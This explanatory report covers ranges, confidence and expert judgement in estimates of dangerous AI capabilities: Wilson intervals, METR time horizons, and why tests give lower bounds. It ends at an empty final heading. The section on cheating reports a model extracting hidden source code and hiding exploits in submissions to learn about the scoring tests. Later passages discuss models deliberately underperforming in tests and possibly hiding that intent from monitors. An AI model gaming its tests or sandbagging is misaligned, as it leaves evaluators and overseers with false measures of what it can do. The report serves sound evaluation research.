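# Ranges, Weights and Expert Judgement in Estimates of Dangerous AI Capabilities

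## What does a range around an AI capability estimate mean?

A capability estimate is a judgement about what an AI system can do, such as find and exploit a flaw in a company's software or guide a novice through a laboratory procedure. AI developers, government institutes and independent researchers make these estimates to decide whether to release a system and what safeguards it needs. Their evidence is usually limited, because tests cover only some of the tasks that matter, a system may behave differently outside testing, and there are no decades of accident records to consult. So analysts often give three numbers: a best estimate, which is the value they think most likely or most central, a lower bound and an upper bound. These numbers are easy to misread, and many misreadings start with confusion about what the range is around.

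### Capability, uplift and harm

A capability is what a system does under stated conditions, such as which tools, how much computing time and how many attempts it is given. Uplift is how much the system increases a person's or group's chance of success, or the scale of what they can do, compared with not having it. Harm is the resulting damage in the world, measured in dollars or deaths. Analysts put ranges around all three, but a range for one cannot be used as a range for another.

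Touzet, Papadatos and colleagues (2025), in *The Role of Risk Modeling in Advanced AI Risk Management*, treat a capability as a source of risk and a capability score as an input to a risk estimate, because the risk also depends on how attackers behave, which targets they choose and how an attack leads to damage. Murray, Barrett and colleagues (2025), in *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling*, use a procedure that keeps capability and risk separate. They first estimate what attackers achieve with little or no AI, then how a system of a given capability would change that baseline, and finally the resulting damage.

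An AI system can have low capability but provide high uplift, or the reverse. A system that always fails to complete an attack on its own has an unaided score of zero, but its uplift is large if it can manage the one step that had defeated a criminal group. Another system may complete the attack alone and add almost nothing for a group that could already do it. Suppose a group succeeds in 10% of its attempts without AI and 16% with it. The uplift is six percentage points, or a factor of 1.6, and neither figure appears in the system's own test results. Estimating harm requires more information. Murray and colleagues model it from the number of attackers, the attempts each makes in a year, the chance that an attempt succeeds and the damage from each success. An AI system could increase the first two, because cheap help draws in more attackers and each works faster, without making any single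 attempt more likely to succeed.

### System X

In a hypothetical example, an analyst estimates the chance that "system X" completes a specified multi-step task on a test network unaided, meaning that a person starts the run and then does not intervene. The analyst's best estimate is 15%, with a lower bound of 5% and an upper bound of 40%. This range describes the system's own capability, not its uplift (how much it would help a person do the task) or the damage it might cause.

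Even as a capability range it is incomplete, because the bounds mean little without a confidence level. Suppose a regulator wants extra safeguards on any system whose chance of completing the task exceeds 40%, the upper bound of the range. If the analyst is 90% confident that the true chance lies within the bounds, and splits the remaining 10% evenly between the two ends, the analyst thinks there is a one in 20 chance that system X exceeds the regulator's threshold. If the analyst is only 50% confident in the same bounds, that chance is one in four, five times as high.

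For system X the bounds form a 90% range, meaning the analyst sees a 5% chance that the true value is below 5% and a 5% chance that it is above 40%. Murray and colleagues also use 5% and 95% bounds, and an exchange in their appendix shows how easily people can misstate them. They sent a cybersecurity expert a table of estimates with columns for the 5% bound, the mode and the 95% bound, and the expert's reply called these "5th/mode/90th".

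The best estimate needs the same care. System X's range is lopsided, extending 10 percentage points below the best estimate and 25 above it, so the mode, median and mean differ. The mode is the single most likely value. The median has half the analyst's belief on each side. The mean is the average of all the possible values, weighted by how strongly the analyst believes in each. For system X, 15% is the mode. A Beta distribution (a flexible family of curves for quantities between 0 and 1) with parameters 2.5 and 9.5 closely fits the mode and the two bounds, and its median is about 19% and its mean about 21%.

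An analyst estimating the chance that system X succeeds on its next run should average over every success rate it might have, which gives the mean, 21%. Using the mode instead would understate the chance by more than a quarter. The mean can also be lower than the mode. For one step of a ransomware attack on a small business, in which the attacker gains administrator rights, Murray and colleagues gave a mode of 70% with bounds of 25% and 90%. The range extends further below the mode than above it, which pulls the mean below 70%.

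The confidence level even affects the mean. For quantities with no natural ceiling, such as the number of attacks in a year, Murray and colleagues use a relative of the Beta called the PERT distribution, whose mean is

μ = (a + 4m + b) / 6

where m is the mode and a and b are the absolute minimum and maximum. Someone who put system X's 5% and 40% into this formula as absolute limits would get a mean of 17.5%, well short of 21%, having quietly ruled out everything beyond the bounds. Murray and colleagues avoid the mistake by adjusting a and b until the percentiles of the curve match the ones the expert gave.

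### Which doubts are inside the range

The range for system X is a credible interval, which shows what the analyst believes given everything the analyst knows. A confidence interval is written the same way but means something different. Testers might run system X 20 times, count the successes and apply a formula designed so that, if the whole exercise were repeated many times, 90% of the intervals it produced would contain the true success rate. The 90% describes the formula rather than any single interval. The formula uses only the 20 results, so the interval doesn't account for any worry that the testers gave the system poor tools.

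Wilson, Kang and colleagues (2026), in *Applications of Risk Science to AI Fairness Evaluation*, argue that frequencies from a sample are therefore not enough to describe lack of knowledge, and that evaluators should also state subjective probabilities. In their example, an evaluator puts the chance of a model producing inaccurate information between 25% and 50%, rather than at 40%. This means the evaluator considers it at least as likely as getting two heads in two coin flips, and at most as likely as getting one head in one flip. Such a range is an interval probability, one of several alternatives to a single probability distribution. Murray and colleagues use "confidence interval" and "credible interval" more or less interchangeably for their experts' bounds, but "credible interval" is the accurate name because those bounds record beliefs.

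Epistemic uncertainty comes from a lack of knowledge, and more evidence could reduce it. Aleatory uncertainty is the variation that remains even when the process is fully known. *A Comparison for Non-Specialists of Workflow Steps and Similarity of Factor Rankings* (2025) uses the usual example of which face of a die will land upward. *The use of multiple models within an organisation* (2020) gives a more useful example, a coin that may or may not be fair. Anyone betting on a single toss faces both epistemic uncertainty about whether the coin is fair and aleatory uncertainty about how it will land.

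System X is like a coin of that kind. Nobody knows its success rate, and more runs would narrow the doubt. Even if everyone knew that the rate was exactly 15%, the next run could still go either way. The range of 5% to 40% covers only doubt about the rate, not how results will vary from run to run. Murray and colleagues give the same warning about their experts' intervals. Some of the doubt may also come from vague definitions, which Kutej and Rass (2026) count as a form of epistemic uncertainty in *Methods for Uncertainty Representation in Risk Management*, a review of the risk literature. For example, it may be unclear whether a run still counts as "unaided" if a technician restarts a crashed tool. Settling that could narrow the range before anyone runs another test.

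The border between the two kinds depends on the analyst's model. Kiureghian and Ditlevsen (2009), in *Aleatory or epistemic?*, call an uncertainty epistemic if the modeller sees a possibility of reducing it and aleatory if not. *Extending Epistemic Uncertainty Beyond Parameters Would Assist in Designing Reliable LLMs* (2025) likewise holds that the distinction is unambiguous only within a given model. If testers noticed that system X fails mainly when a particular defensive program is running, part of what had looked like luck would become something they could check. Touzet and colleagues think most of the uncertainty about AI is epistemic. There is little historical data, outside researchers often lack access to the systems, and developers fit a system's internal structure to data instead of designing it part by part, so they have no blueprint from which to predict its behaviour. Touzet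 and colleagues expect much of this uncertainty to last as long as developers keep building systems this way.

Structural uncertainty is epistemic uncertainty about whether a model is right, as distinct from uncertainty about the numbers that go into it. The US National Academies, writing about environmental decisions, likewise list model uncertainty separately from parameter uncertainty and natural variability. Touzet and colleagues give the example of fitting a straight line to a curved relationship. The line stays wrong however much data the analyst collects.

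Suppose the network task has five steps and testers know for certain that system X completes each one 70% of the time. If success at one step has no bearing on success at the next, the chance of completing all five is 0.7⁵, or about 17%. If a single underlying skill decides every step, so that a run that passes one step passes them all, the chance is 70%. The two answers differ by a factor of four even though the success rate for each step is known exactly. Watching complete runs would help resolve the difference, but further measurement of the separate steps would not. Touzet and colleagues describe a similar problem in modelling phishing, where a naive model treats each attempt as independent. Real attackers learn from their first 100 failures, so the model underestimates the chance that one eventually gets through.

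A range around one central value handles this badly, because the midpoint between 17% and 70% is about 44%, a figure that neither model supports. The analyst needs to say how much to believe each model by giving it a branch weight, with the weights summing to one. Combining the models' answers in those proportions produces a weighted range. Only models that somebody has thought of can be given weights. Kutej and Rass keep a separate category, ignorance, for cases where the relevant outcomes or mechanisms are unknown and no plausible range can be meaningfully specified.

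### Six levels of treatment

These methods came to AI from nuclear and other safety engineering. Aven and Zio (2011) write that probabilistic risk assessment was first applied to large technological systems in the early 1970s, when it was used for nuclear power plants.

Paté-Cornell (1996), working in the same tradition, set out six levels of thoroughness in dealing with uncertainty in *Uncertainties in risk analysis*. Touzet and colleagues have restated them for AI. The right-hand column of the table below applies each level to attacks that use system X, with invented figures.

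| Level | What the analyst produces | Attacks using system X |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | The name of a hazard | "This system could help someone take over a company's network" |
| 1 | A worst case, with no probability | The total loss if every possible target falls |
| 2 | A plausible upper bound | The largest loss anyone could reasonably expect |
| 3 | A best estimate (mean, median or mode) | $20 million a year |
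| 4 | One risk curve, giving the chance of a loss at least as large as each amount | A 10% chance of losing $100 million or more in a year |
| 5 | A family of risk curves, whose spread reflects disagreement or lack of knowledge | A 2% chance of that loss on one expert's curve, 18% on another's |

The distinction between epistemic and aleatory uncertainty becomes useful in the step from level 4 to level 5. If one expert puts the chance of a $100 million loss at 2% and another puts it at 18%, their average is 10%, the same as for two experts who both say 10%. A level 4 curve is the same at that point in both cases, even though research might settle the first pair's disagreement, and settling it could change the decision.

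Accounts of level 2 differ. Touzet and colleagues describe it as the maximum damage to the subgroups most likely to suffer it. *Uncertainty in Quantitative Risk Analysis*, a 2002 Lund University dissertation, describes a "quasi-worst case", the worst conditions that one can reasonably expect, and calls this by far the most common approach in many branches of engineering. The dissertation also reports Paté-Cornell's objection that ranking risks by their upper bounds may give a different order from ranking them by their means. The same problem applies to capability estimates. A second, better understood system with a range of 20% to 30% would have a lower upper bound than system X but a higher mean, at around 25%.

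All six levels concern losses, so a capability range by itself, however careful, belongs near the bottom of the scale, as a good description of a hazard. Touzet and colleagues want high-stakes decisions about AI to rest on the upper levels, but they find that published attempts at AI risk estimation mostly stop at measuring capabilities. Paté-Cornell was more relaxed, pointing out that a full analysis can be complex and costly and that people have long made sound decisions without treating uncertainty explicitly. Level 0 may be enough where a safeguard is cheap and the hazard is obvious.

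Murray and colleagues' method does not fit neatly into any one level. Their simulation varies each input to reflect the experts' uncertainty, but they left out chance variation in outcomes to keep the model easy to follow. The resulting range is therefore around expected annual damage and does not show how bad one unlucky year could be. They accept that they probably underestimate total risk where rare, enormous losses dominate.

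A more elaborate analysis also produces more numbers, and Touzet and colleagues warn that people give numbers too much weight, especially numbers that look precise. False precision means reporting more digits, or a narrower range, than the evidence supports. If system X succeeds in three runs out of 20 and the testers report a rate of "15.0%", they imply that they can tell 15.0% from 15.1%, when one more success would have moved the result to 20%. Leaving out the range is a cruder and common form of the same fault. In the studies of AI hiring tools that Wilson and colleagues reviewed, 75% of the results had no estimate of variability.

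## How wide is the range around a measured test result?

Even a well-designed test gives a result with a range around it, because a limited number of attempts gives only a rough estimate of a system's success rate. This uncertainty, called sampling error, is the easiest part of the range to calculate, and with ten attempts it is very large.

### Ten attempts at one attack

In April 2026, the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced AI systems, reported that Anthropic's model Claude Mythos Preview had finished a 32-step simulated attack in 3 of 10 attempts. In May it reported 6 of 10 for a newer checkpoint (a later saved version of the model), so the success rate appeared to have doubled.

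The Wilson interval is a standard way to put a range around a count like this. It contains every true success rate p that would make the observed rate p̂ unsurprising, which for a 95% interval means within 1.96 standard errors:

|p̂ − p| ≤ 1.96 × √(p(1 − p) / n)

Here n is the number of attempts, and the square root is the standard error, the typical distance between an observed rate and the true one. If the model's true rate were 11%, the standard error would be about 10 percentage points, and a result of 30% would be just under two standard errors above the true rate. If the true rate were 60%, the standard error would be about 15 points, and 30% would be just under two standard errors below it. Rates below about 11% or above about 60% fail the condition, so those are the limits of the interval for 3 successes in 10 attempts. For 6 in 10, the interval is about 31% to 83%.

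Many people use a simpler formula that puts the observed rate inside the square root. For 3 of 10 it gives 2% to 58%, which is tolerable. For 1 of 10 it gives a lower bound of −9%, and for 10 of 10 it gives a range with no width, even though a system that succeeds ten times can still fail.

The two Wilson intervals both include every rate from 31% to 60%. If both versions of the model really succeed 45% of the time, one set of ten attempts would produce three or fewer successes about 27% of the time, and another would produce six or more about 26% of the time. AISI's results could therefore easily have come from two equally capable versions. They could also have come from versions that differ enormously, since a common method for combining two Wilson intervals puts the change between 12 points worse and 60 points better. The best estimate is still an improvement of 30 points, and some improvement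 is more likely than not.

Overlap between two systems' ranges is by itself a poor test of whether the systems differ. If one system succeeded in 30 of 100 attempts and another in 45 of 100, their ranges would overlap slightly, yet two equally good systems would produce a gap that large only about 3% of the time. Calculating a range for the difference is better. Running more attempts is better still, although halving the width of a range takes about four times as many.

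For the hypothetical system X, three successes in 20 runs give a 90% Wilson interval of 6% to 32%. The analyst's range of 5% to 40% is wider because it also covers doubts about the test itself.

Another limit of AISI's ten attempts is that they all used the same simulated attack. They show how often the model finishes that attack, but the Wilson interval doesn't cover how the model would do against a different network. To estimate that, testers need many tasks and a way to summarise results on tasks of very different difficulty.

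### From human task times to a time horizon

METR, a research non-profit, summarises an AI system's performance by its time horizon. This is how long skilled humans take to do tasks that the system completes at a stated success rate, usually 50%. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (Kwa, West and colleagues, 2025) introduced the method.

METR starts by paying professionals in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity to attempt each task against the clock. It takes the geometric mean of the successful times, so that times of one hour and four hours average to two hours. AI systems then attempt the same tasks, usually six to eight times each, and every attempt counts as a pass or a fail. METR fits a curve to each system's results:

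p = 1 / (1 + e^(−β(log h − log t)))

where p is the chance of success on a task that takes people time t. The fitting procedure chooses h and β to match the observed passes and fails as closely as possible. β sets how steeply success falls as tasks get longer. When t equals h the exponent is zero and p is one half, so h is the 50% time horizon.

If an invented system has a 50% time horizon (h) of 8 hours and a β of 0.6, the curve implies a 78% chance of success on a one-hour task and a 22% chance on a 64-hour task. The system reaches 80% only on tasks of about 48 minutes or less, a tenth of its 50% time horizon, so any stated time horizon has to include the success rate.

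METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, a web page that tracks the results, gives GPT-5 a time horizon of about 2 hours 17 minutes. On tasks that take people between 90 minutes and three hours, GPT-5 always succeeded at about a third, always failed at about a third, and had mixed results on the rest. So a two-hour time horizon doesn't mean that a system has an even chance at each two-hour task, as people often assume. Another common misreading is that the system can work alone for two hours. Because success varies so much between tasks of similar length, the choice of tasks greatly affects the result, and the interval has to allow for a different choice.

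METR does this by resampling, a technique known as the bootstrap. Time Horizon 1.1, the version METR introduced in January 2026, has 228 tasks, grouped into 79 families of similar tasks. A computer draws 79 families at random, putting each one back before the next draw, so some come up more than once and others not at all. It draws tasks within each family the same way, then attempts within each task. It then fits the curve to the resampled data and records where the curve crosses 50%. Kwa and colleagues repeated this process 10,000 times. The 95% interval is the range that remains after removing the lowest and highest 2.5% of the results.

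Drawing whole families matters because a system that can do one task in a family can often do the others. Treating the tasks in a family as independent evidence would make the interval too narrow. For the same reason, METR weights each task by one over the square root of its family's size, so a family of 16 tasks counts as much as four unrelated tasks.

### Too few long tasks

METR's figure for Claude Mythos Preview was "at least 16 hours", with a 95% interval of 8.5 to 55 hours. METR probably wrote "at least" because, as it warns, this set of tasks gives unreliable measurements above 16 hours. The true value could still be below 16 hours, since the interval starts at about half that.

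Only five of the 228 tasks take people 16 hours or more, as the technology news site The Decoder pointed out. Locating the 50% crossing requires some tasks that the system mostly passes and some that it mostly fails. Once a system passes many of the longest tasks, a handful of failures determines the far end of the curve. Any given task family is missing from about 37% of the resamples, and when one of the few families with long tasks drops out, the crossing can move a long way, much further up than down. *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance* (Lee, 2026) quotes METR's David Rein as saying, "When we say the measurement is extremely noisy, we really mean it." It notes that the interval for Claude Opus 4.6, an earlier Anthropic model with a best estimate of 12 hours, ran from 5 to 66 hours.

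Adding long tasks narrows the interval. When METR (2026) raised the number of tasks of eight hours or more from 14 to 31 in January, the upper bound for Claude Opus 4.5 fell from 4.4 to 2.3 times the best estimate. But long tasks are expensive to time, so METR had measured human times for only five of the 31 and relied on estimates for the others. Adding tasks therefore replaced some of the sampling error with uncertainty about how long the tasks take humans.

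METR updated its time horizons again in November 2026, adding more open-ended tasks and tasks that it estimates would take people far longer, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). In one open-ended task, AI models designed new AI evaluations, and METR's researchers scored them and found none useful. Such scoring depends on human judgement, which can also vary. METR's report on the update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), adds in its full title that these capabilities "are getting harder to measure".

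### What the printed interval omits

Resampling repeats the same analysis on reshuffled data, so a mistake in the analysis affects every repeat and can't be detected from the interval. In early 2026, METR found such a mistake in its fitting procedure, a penalty on steep curves that made every curve a little too shallow. For the most capable models, a shallower curve crosses 50% at a longer task length, so the penalty had inflated their results. In a March note on modelling assumptions, METR (2026) reported that removing it had cut recent models' 50% time horizons by up to 20%.

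The note also examined choices on which reasonable analysts might differ. The result for Claude Opus 4.6 was the most sensitive to these choices because the model was closest to the end of the task range.

| Analysis of Claude Opus 4.6 | 50% time horizon |
| --- | --- |
| METR's standard method, after the fix | 11 h 59 min |
| Every task under 15 minutes counted as a pass | about 9 h |
| Correction for errors in human task times | 7 h 38 min |
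| Only tasks that METR has kept private | 7 h 11 min |
| Private tasks only, with the correction for human times | 5 h 20 min |

A better record on tasks under 15 minutes surprisingly produced a lower 50% time horizon because of the shape of the curve. METR's formula predicts almost certain success on very short tasks, so a few careless failures there count heavily against a steep curve, and the fitting procedure flattens it. Without those failures, the curve can drop more steeply and cross 50% at a shorter task length. The 80% time horizon, however, almost doubled, to over two hours.

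The drop on private tasks came almost entirely from leaving out five public machine-learning research tasks, on which Opus 4.6 had done very well. A model may have seen public tasks in training, but Anthropic told METR that it had not trained on them, and simple checks found no sign of memorised task information. METR suspected that the drop mainly shows how much a few tasks can affect the result.

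The correction for human times addresses errors in t, which the standard method treats as exactly known. METR estimated that 80% of single timed attempts fall within a factor of about three of a task's true length, and 80% of researchers' estimates fall within a factor of four. With errors this large, the tasks that appear longest are disproportionately ones whose length had been overestimated, which tends to inflate the time horizons of the best systems. METR added more error to the task times, measured how the results changed, and extrapolated back to zero error. That is a long extrapolation, and METR could not rule out a true reduction in time horizons of anywhere from nothing to 60%.

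Every figure in the table lies within the interval of 5 to 66 hours. METR found this somewhat reassuring and concluded that the choice of tasks, which the interval does cover, was still the largest source of uncertainty. That is fair as a point about the interval's width, but the alternative figures are all below the standard one. If most reasonable changes lower the result, the best estimate may need to come down, even if the interval around it is wide.

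However, some possible corrections would raise METR's time horizons. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026), a pseudonymous forum post, took account of failed human attempts. METR averages only the successful times, which may make hard tasks look shorter than they are, and including the failures raised time horizons by 28% to 47%. Allowing for uncertainty in the human times widened the intervals by 14%. A systematic error in those times as large as the typical difference between two people would have a much larger effect, moving every time horizon up or down by a factor of 2.3. An AI system wrote nearly all of the code for this analysis, so the exact figures need checking.

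### When the system cheats

Scoring rules can matter more than any of these choices. In June, METR (2026) tested OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol and detected cheating at a higher rate than for any public model it had run with the same basic agent software. METR defines cheating as exploiting bugs in the test environment or using strategies that the task forbids. In one task, the model extracted hidden source code that detailed the expected answer. In another, it hid exploits in its intermediate submissions to reveal information about the tests used to score its work.

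METR calculated the 50% time horizon in three ways.

| Treatment of cheating attempts | Best estimate | 95% interval |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Count as failures (METR's standard rule) | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Discard | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count as successes | over 270 hours | not given |

The upper bound of 11,400 hours, more than five years of full-time work, is so high because discarding the cheating attempts left no data for several of the long tasks that constrain the curve. A reader who saw only the standard result would have a range that ends at 40 hours, well below the best estimate under either of the other rules. Resampling would not reveal this difference, because every resample uses the scoring rule the analyst chose.

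The three rules measure different things, so none is simply correct. Counting a cheat as a failure measures what the model achieves while following the rules, and it will understate the model's skill if the model could have solved the task honestly but found a shortcut first. Counting it as a success measures how often the model passes by any means. Discarding it assumes that the tasks on which the model cheated are much like the others, which is doubtful if models cheat more on hard tasks. An analyst of cyber risk might care about the shortcuts themselves, because attackers also look for unguarded routes to hidden files.

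METR did not consider any of the three numbers a robust measurement. It relied instead on other benchmark scores from OpenAI and on the long-term trend. Based on these, METR judged that the model was not far above the best existing systems, The Decoder reported.

### A flat stretch in the difficulty of tasks

METR's standard curve also assumes that every doubling of human time makes a task harder for AI by the same amount. Nguyen and Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, tested this with METR's data on 228 tasks and 26 AI systems. They wrote the chance of success as

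log(p / (1 − p)) = α − β f(log t)

where α is the ability of a particular system and f converts human time into difficulty for AI. METR's method amounts to making f a straight line. Nguyen and Fithian used a spline, a smooth curve made of joined pieces, which could bend but could never turn downwards, so a longer task never counted as easier on average. All 26 systems shared the same spline and the same β. METR had earlier tried a separate flexible curve for each system without improving its predictions, and Nguyen and Fithian think the separation was probably the reason. A second version of their model also gave each task its own difficulty, part of which it shared with the rest of its family.

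The spline was close to a straight line over most of the range but nearly flat between 2 and 30 minutes. On average, a task that takes a person 25 minutes is hardly more difficult for these systems than one that takes 3 minutes. Increasing the time horizon from 3 minutes to 30 is therefore a much smaller achievement than increasing it from 30 minutes to 5 hours, even though both are tenfold increases and look the same on METR's chart.

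The flat stretch also makes estimates less precise, because where difficulty barely changes with task length, a tiny difference in ability moves the 50% crossing a long way. The new model substantially changed the estimates for the six systems that had time horizons between 2 and 15 minutes under METR's method. Some of the new values fell outside METR's original 95% intervals, which had not happened with the alternatives METR tried in March. For the most capable systems, the straight line and the spline gave nearly the same curve, so the flat stretch barely changes their figures. However, Nguyen and Fithian warn that nobody knows whether the line stays straight for tasks longer than the ones they analysed.

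A flexible curve will always fit the data used to build it at least as well as a straight line, so the two should be compared on data not used to fit them. Nguyen and Fithian divided the 79 task families into five groups, fitted each model to four of them, and used it to predict results in the fifth, repeating this for each group. They kept families whole because fitting a model to one task in a family helps it predict the others. One of the measures they used to score the predictions, the Brier score, is the squared difference between the predicted chance of success and the result, counted as 1 for success and 0 for failure. A prediction of 80% therefore gets a penalty of 0.04 if the system succeeds and 0.64 if it fails.

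Combining four scores with three ways of weighting the tasks gave 12 comparisons, and both versions of their model had a better average score than the straight line in all 12. The comparisons reuse the same results, so they are far from 12 independent confirmations. Much of the gain also came from systems in the 2 to 15 minute range. The evidence for the bend comes from the pooled data, because for most individual systems the uncertainty was too large to show any improvement.

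### Error bars for small and clustered tests

Nguyen and Fithian also checked how much new information repeated runs provide. If runs on the same task were independent given the task's length, about 60% of the sets of repeated runs should have been all passes or all fails, but 83% were. A system that passes a task once will probably pass it again, so an eighth run on the same task adds much less information than a first run on a new one.

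A standard formula shows what this does to a range. If a test has n results in groups of m, and ρ is the correlation between results in the same group, the test contains about as much information as

n / (1 + (m − 1)ρ)

independent results. Suppose a test has 100 tasks in ten families of ten, with a correlation of 0.5 within each family. It is then worth about 18 independent tasks, and an interval that ignores the families is less than half as wide as it should be.

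Someone planning a test on a fixed budget should therefore add more tasks from more families before adding repeats, and should treat the family as the unit when calculating the range. To compare two systems, the analyst should give both the same tasks and calculate the difference on each task before averaging. Kwa and colleagues point out that errors in time horizons are highly correlated between models, because an unusually easy set of tasks raises every model's result. Much of that shared error cancels when one result is subtracted from the other, so two systems whose separate intervals overlap heavily may still be easy to rank.

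Repeated runs are still useful when the question is about one particular task, as it is for system X. AISI's ten attempts give a reasonable but rough estimate of how often Claude Mythos Preview completes that 32-step attack. They may provide little more evidence about simulated networks in general than a single result would.

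## Why do tests show a minimum, and how is a maximum argued for?

Running more attempts gives a better estimate of how a system performs in one test set-up, but an analyst of dangerous capabilities usually wants to know how it would perform for someone who got the best out of it. Tests are much better at showing that a capability exists than that it doesn't. A system that breaks into a test network has shown that it can, but one that fails doesn't necessarily lack the skill. The testers may have written poor instructions, left out a useful tool or stopped the run too soon, or the system may have held back.

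*What AI evaluations for preventing catastrophic risks can and cannot do* (Barnett and Thiergart, 2024) concludes that tests can set a lower bound on a system's capabilities but not an upper one. Its main example is GPT-4 Turbo, an OpenAI model. The model at first exploited only 5% of the buffer overflows (a common type of memory error) in CyberSecEval 2, a benchmark of software flaws. Project Naptime then gave the same model a better scaffold, the software that lets a model use tools and act on the results. The model then exploited 71% with one attempt at each flaw and 100% with several. Building a better scaffold is one form of capability elicitation, the effort to get a system to perform its best in a test.

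The lower bound has limits too. One success in 20 attempts proves that a system can do a task, but at 95% confidence, its true success rate could be as low as 0.3%. Success on one task, such as AISI's simulated attack, also may not carry over to others.

### A model of missed capabilities

Bova, Di Stefano and Han (2024), in *Quantifying Detection Rates for Dangerous Capabilities*, turned this asymmetry into a formal model. They put capabilities on a single scale of danger, with tests at many points along it. The evaluators' estimate is the highest level at which the system passes a test. Tests above the system's true level always fail, and tests below it sometimes fail too, so the estimate can fall short of the truth but never exceed it. The chance that the estimate is no higher than level y is

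F(y) = exp(−∫ r(u) du)

where the integral runs from y up to the system's true level, and r(u) is the sensitivity of the tests at level u. The more sensitive the tests in that gap, the smaller the chance that all of them miss.

In Bova and colleagues' illustration, danger runs from 0 to 10 and the threshold that matters for policy is 5. If sensitivity is 0.5 throughout, a system at level 10 has an e^(−2.5), or about 8%, chance of appearing to be below the threshold, and the average estimate is about 2 points too low. If evaluators lack the resources to build harder tests and sensitivity drops to 0.1 above level 6, the chance of missing the system rises to about 40%. It exceeds 80% if the threshold itself lies in the low-sensitivity range. Bova and colleagues invented these numbers, but they expect the pattern because tests for greater dangers are harder to build and competition between developers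 leaves less time and money for building them.

The model by Bova and colleagues assumes that tests can miss a capability but never falsely show one, so it isn't independent evidence that tests always underestimate. They acknowledge that they excluded false positives to keep the mathematics manageable. Real tests produce false positives, for example when a system cheats or has seen the answers in training.

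Later work supports the point about test conditions. *Frontier Lag*, a 2026 audit of academic papers on AI capabilities, argues that a capability claim without details of how the capability was elicited describes only a testing configuration. It cites METR's finding that, on some tasks, changing the elicitation affected results far more than changing the model version. *Scaffold Effects on GAIA* (2026) points out that Kwa and colleagues regard their time horizons as reasonable lower bounds for the same reason.

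### No successes in 20 attempts

Failures still provide information about the conditions that the testers used. Suppose an early version of system X failed the network task in all 20 attempts. If its true success rate was p, the chance of 20 failures in a row was (1 − p)²⁰. The highest rate that leaves at least a 5% chance of this result is

p = 1 − 0.05^(1/20) ≈ 0.14

So at 95% confidence, the success rate could be as high as 14%. The Wilson interval described earlier gives a slightly higher limit, 16%, mainly because it leaves 2.5% at the upper end instead of 5%. The 14% limit is roughly three divided by the number of attempts. Getting that limit below 1% would take 299 attempts with no success.

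A success rate at the upper bound of 14% would be serious if an attacker could keep trying, since ten attempts would produce at least one success 78% of the time. However, an analyst who began by treating every success rate as equally likely would have a mean estimate of 4.5% after the 20 failures.

Like any sampling interval, this one covers only further attempts with the same instructions, tools and budget. If testers had run GPT-4 Turbo thousands of times with the original scaffold, they would have got a very narrow range around 5%, and the 71% the model later achieved would have been far outside that range.

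### Arguments for an upper bound

The most direct argument for an upper bound is that the evaluators tried at least as hard as an attacker would. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025), from Google DeepMind, sets the target as the score that a motivated bad actor could reach through further training, better prompts or more computing time. Google DeepMind considers a higher target probably too conservative. There is always some way to improve a score, and Google DeepMind leaves open how much effort is enough.

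Evaluators have some advantages over attackers. Barnett and Thiergart suggest that evaluators could test versions of a model without safety training, or train a system specifically on dangerous tasks. Anthropic took the first approach with Claude Mythos 5.1, released in September 2026. Refusals were lowering scores in several biology tests, so Anthropic used an earlier "helpful-only" version with the safeguards against harmful answers removed. Even that version occasionally refused or underperformed. Such advantages disappear if attackers steal the model's weights, the numbers that determine its behaviour. A government with skilled staff may also be better than the evaluators at eliciting the model's capabilities.

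*On Distinguishing Capability Elicitation from Capability Creation in Post-Training* (2026) separates training that makes existing behaviour more likely from training that expands what a model can do. An attacker who can train the model may be able to do both, so an upper bound has to allow for new capabilities as well as hidden ones.

The argument from effort is weakest for an AI system that acts on its own, because the system might use abilities that no human managed to bring out, or deliberately underperform in tests. For Claude Opus 4.6, Anthropic had a model check a random sample of 1,000 test transcripts for signs of holding back or refusing. Zvi Mowshowitz (2026), in *Claude Opus 4.6*, objects that this check relies on the tested model revealing its intention in its visible reasoning, which future models may not do.

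Another approach is to test something easier than the dangerous task. If system X can't complete the first two steps on a poorly defended network, it probably can't complete all five on a well-defended one. This argument is reasonable until the system starts passing the easier tasks. Claude Mythos 5.1 scored 0.81 and 0.87 on two long virology tasks, where Anthropic considered any score above 0.80 notable. On a set of virology questions with images, it scored 0.58, while experts averaged 0.221. These scores remove one reason for thinking the model couldn't help someone make a weapon, though they don't prove that it could. Mowshowitz complained about a similar problem with Opus 4.6. Anthropic could no longer use its tests to rule out a high level of autonomous research ability, so it relied on a survey of its employees.

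*What Makes an Evaluation Useful?* (2025) recommends testing both at the critical level and within a margin of it, which gives evaluators some idea of how close a system is to that level. Barnett and Thiergart, however, doubt that warning signs will always come first. An easier capability that is meant to serve as a warning could appear at the same time as the dangerous one if both depend on a third skill. A system that narrowly fails every part of a task might also learn what it lacks from information it receives during the task.

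Evaluators can also compare a new model with earlier ones. If it performs about as well as a model they have studied at length, they have some reason to apply their conclusion about that model to the new one. Anthropic looks at the trend across versions saved during training. This works only if progress is fairly smooth, and a better method of capability elicitation can suddenly improve every model.

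All these arguments concern what the system can do when the evaluators test it. Users later find better prompts and tools, so developers need a safety margin for improvements after the test. Little has been published on how large this margin should be. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) scored one developer 25% on how it allowed for later improvements, because it referred to a "safety buffer" without explaining the method behind it. The same review notes that such improvements are easier to scale up with reasoning models, since users can often get better results by paying for more computing time.

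Anthropic's *Claude 4.1 System Card*, from August 2025, contains a rare numerical rule. Anthropic required new tests once a model had four times the effective compute (computing power used in training, adjusted for better algorithms) or six months' worth of accumulated fine-tuning and other capability elicitation. Anthropic has since rewritten the policy. The card doesn't show that conclusions stay valid until the next tests are due. A margin measured only in training compute would not have accounted for GPT-4 Turbo's jump from 5% to 71%, which came from a new scaffold.

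### A biology trial with no significant difference

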